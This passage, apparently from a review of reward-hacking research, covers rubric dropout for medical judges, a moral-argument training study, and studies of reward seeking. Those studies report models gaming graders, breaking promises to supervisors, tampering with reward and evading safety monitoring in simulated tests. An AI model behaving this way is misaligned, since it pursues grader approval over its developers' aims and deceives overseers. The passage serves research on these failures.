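The peaks and averages are the stronger judge's scores, and "late" means steps 400 to 600. The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's. Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. Stopping ordinary medical training at its peak would give 31.2%, better than any late average in the table, but finding the peak requires regular checks with a stronger judge.

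Dropout reduced the medical gap only slightly, and the gap grew in the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Ignoring 60% of the criteria led to lower medical scores late in training than ignoring none. Dropout worked better when it ignored similar criteria together, since a near-copy of an ignored criterion can otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut. It also cannot make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

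### A model trained on its own moral verdicts

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model would judge moral questions better if training rewarded it for arguing well about them. They used a larger model to extract 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and express each one as a conflict between two duties. They kept the 156 dilemmas in which a logic program confirmed that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and paired each with five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

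They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 as follows:

1. The model writes eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of one theory.
2. The same model compares the quality of the arguments in all 28 pairs, reading each pair in both orders.
3. If it changes its preference when the order changes, the pair counts as a tie.
4. A formula converts the wins, losses and ties into a strength for each argument.
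5. Training makes stronger arguments more likely, after a deduction for length.

The formula adds ties to the Bradley–Terry model by means of a number ν, which is greater than 1:

probability that A beats B = e^(strength of A) / (e^(strength of A) + ν × e^(strength of B))

With ν = 2, two equally strong arguments tie a third of the time, and each wins a third of the time.

The judge's verdicts seemed reasonable before training. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it gave the same verdict whichever argument came first about two thirds of the time. In 78.5% of those cases, it chose the argument that human raters had scored higher. That figure rose to 93.3% where the raters' preference was strongest.

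The researchers then tested the trained model on moral questions from three other collections:

| What they measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
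| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less dependent on the order of the options, but it didn't become a better judge. If two people in a quarrel each told it their side, it would still often agree with both. A developer who tested only whether verdicts stayed the same when the options were reordered would have seen the error rate halve and might have concluded that the model's moral judgement had improved.

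Even the gain in consistency was limited to answering. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, reordering them changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

### What the reward selected

To find out what had earned the rewards, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured 101 features of the model's language and compared its answers on the first and second passes through the same dilemmas. Words of obligation such as "must" and "should" were most strongly linked to reward, and their use rose by one standard deviation. Words such as "because", "though" and "even if" became rarer. The model gave more instructions and fewer reasons and qualifications.

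The same change appeared under all five ethical theories. Kantian vocabulary even became rarer in answers to the Kantian prompts, so the model had learned a way of speaking rather than a moral doctrine. The researchers also trained one version on invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, and another in which the training extended to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Both showed a similar split between consistency and judgement, and both sided with narrators somewhat more often than the main version did.

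Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt had a similar effect. Reordering then changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, and it sided with the narrator less often (26.8%). But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict uses the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt. They haven't tested this directly.

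Whether the model gamed its reward depends partly on what the reward was for. It is also hard to tell whether the proxy score rose during training, because each tournament compares eight arguments from the same stage of training. A high score means an argument was judged better than the other seven, but doesn't show whether arguments improved over time. People didn't rate the trained model's arguments either, so we can't rule out that the judge overrated arguments that merely sounded firm.

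Still, the reward seems better described as a poor proxy, because it was given for good arguments, and someone can argue well for a bad verdict. When the judge compared the model's own arguments, its overall preference was most closely related to its view of how well they dealt with opposing positions, less closely to its view of their logic, and less closely still to its view of their rhetoric. So even a perfect judge of arguments might have given similar rewards.

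If a model exploits a judge's mistakes, a stronger judge helps, as it did with the medical rubrics. But if the reward measures the wrong thing, the developer has to reward something else, such as agreement with careful human verdicts, and then needs people to supply them.

The study is limited because it trained only one small model, and trained each version only once. Each fable has one official moral, which some readers might dispute. The tested model scored how often it accepted the user's framing, although a larger model confirmed the increase. The training rewarded arguments about what someone should do, so the study provides only indirect evidence about scores for outcomes.

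### From gaming a score to following the grader

Gaming one score may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang and colleagues, describes an escalation from exploiting surface features such as length, to manipulating the judge, and finally to tampering with the tests.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a November 2025 Anthropic study in which training on overt gaming increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. They attribute this to models coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that gaming is acceptable, which reduces the conflict between what they ask for and what they reward.

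In a later study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 production environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It remained aligned in tests without a clear grader. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that the effects of training on mostly harmless gaming also spread to other tasks, more so in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. However, the tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for the effects to spread.

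It is hard to tell whether a model pursues its grader's approval or its developers' aims, because both produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The model's written reasoning can help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale. But a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

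Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their graders:

1. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set said the reverse.
2. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised a supervisor something and could complete the task only by breaking the promise.
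3. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. The larger the difference, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

They applied this method to two stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. At the early stage, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completing the task and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At the late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

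The researchers found a weaker version of this trend in 14 coding tests, where the grader and other parties supposedly preferred different styles of code. During training, the model sided with the grader more often, while its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights. Its average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after it was trained in reward gaming.

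The o3 run had no safety training, so its figures don't show how often released models would break a promise. The trend also varied between tests. At the early stage, both sets of documents made promise-breaking less common, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either percentage alone.

The usual fix for a misleading proxy, adding training cases in which it differs from the intended goal, may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets just as much reward in those cases as a model that pursues the intended goal.
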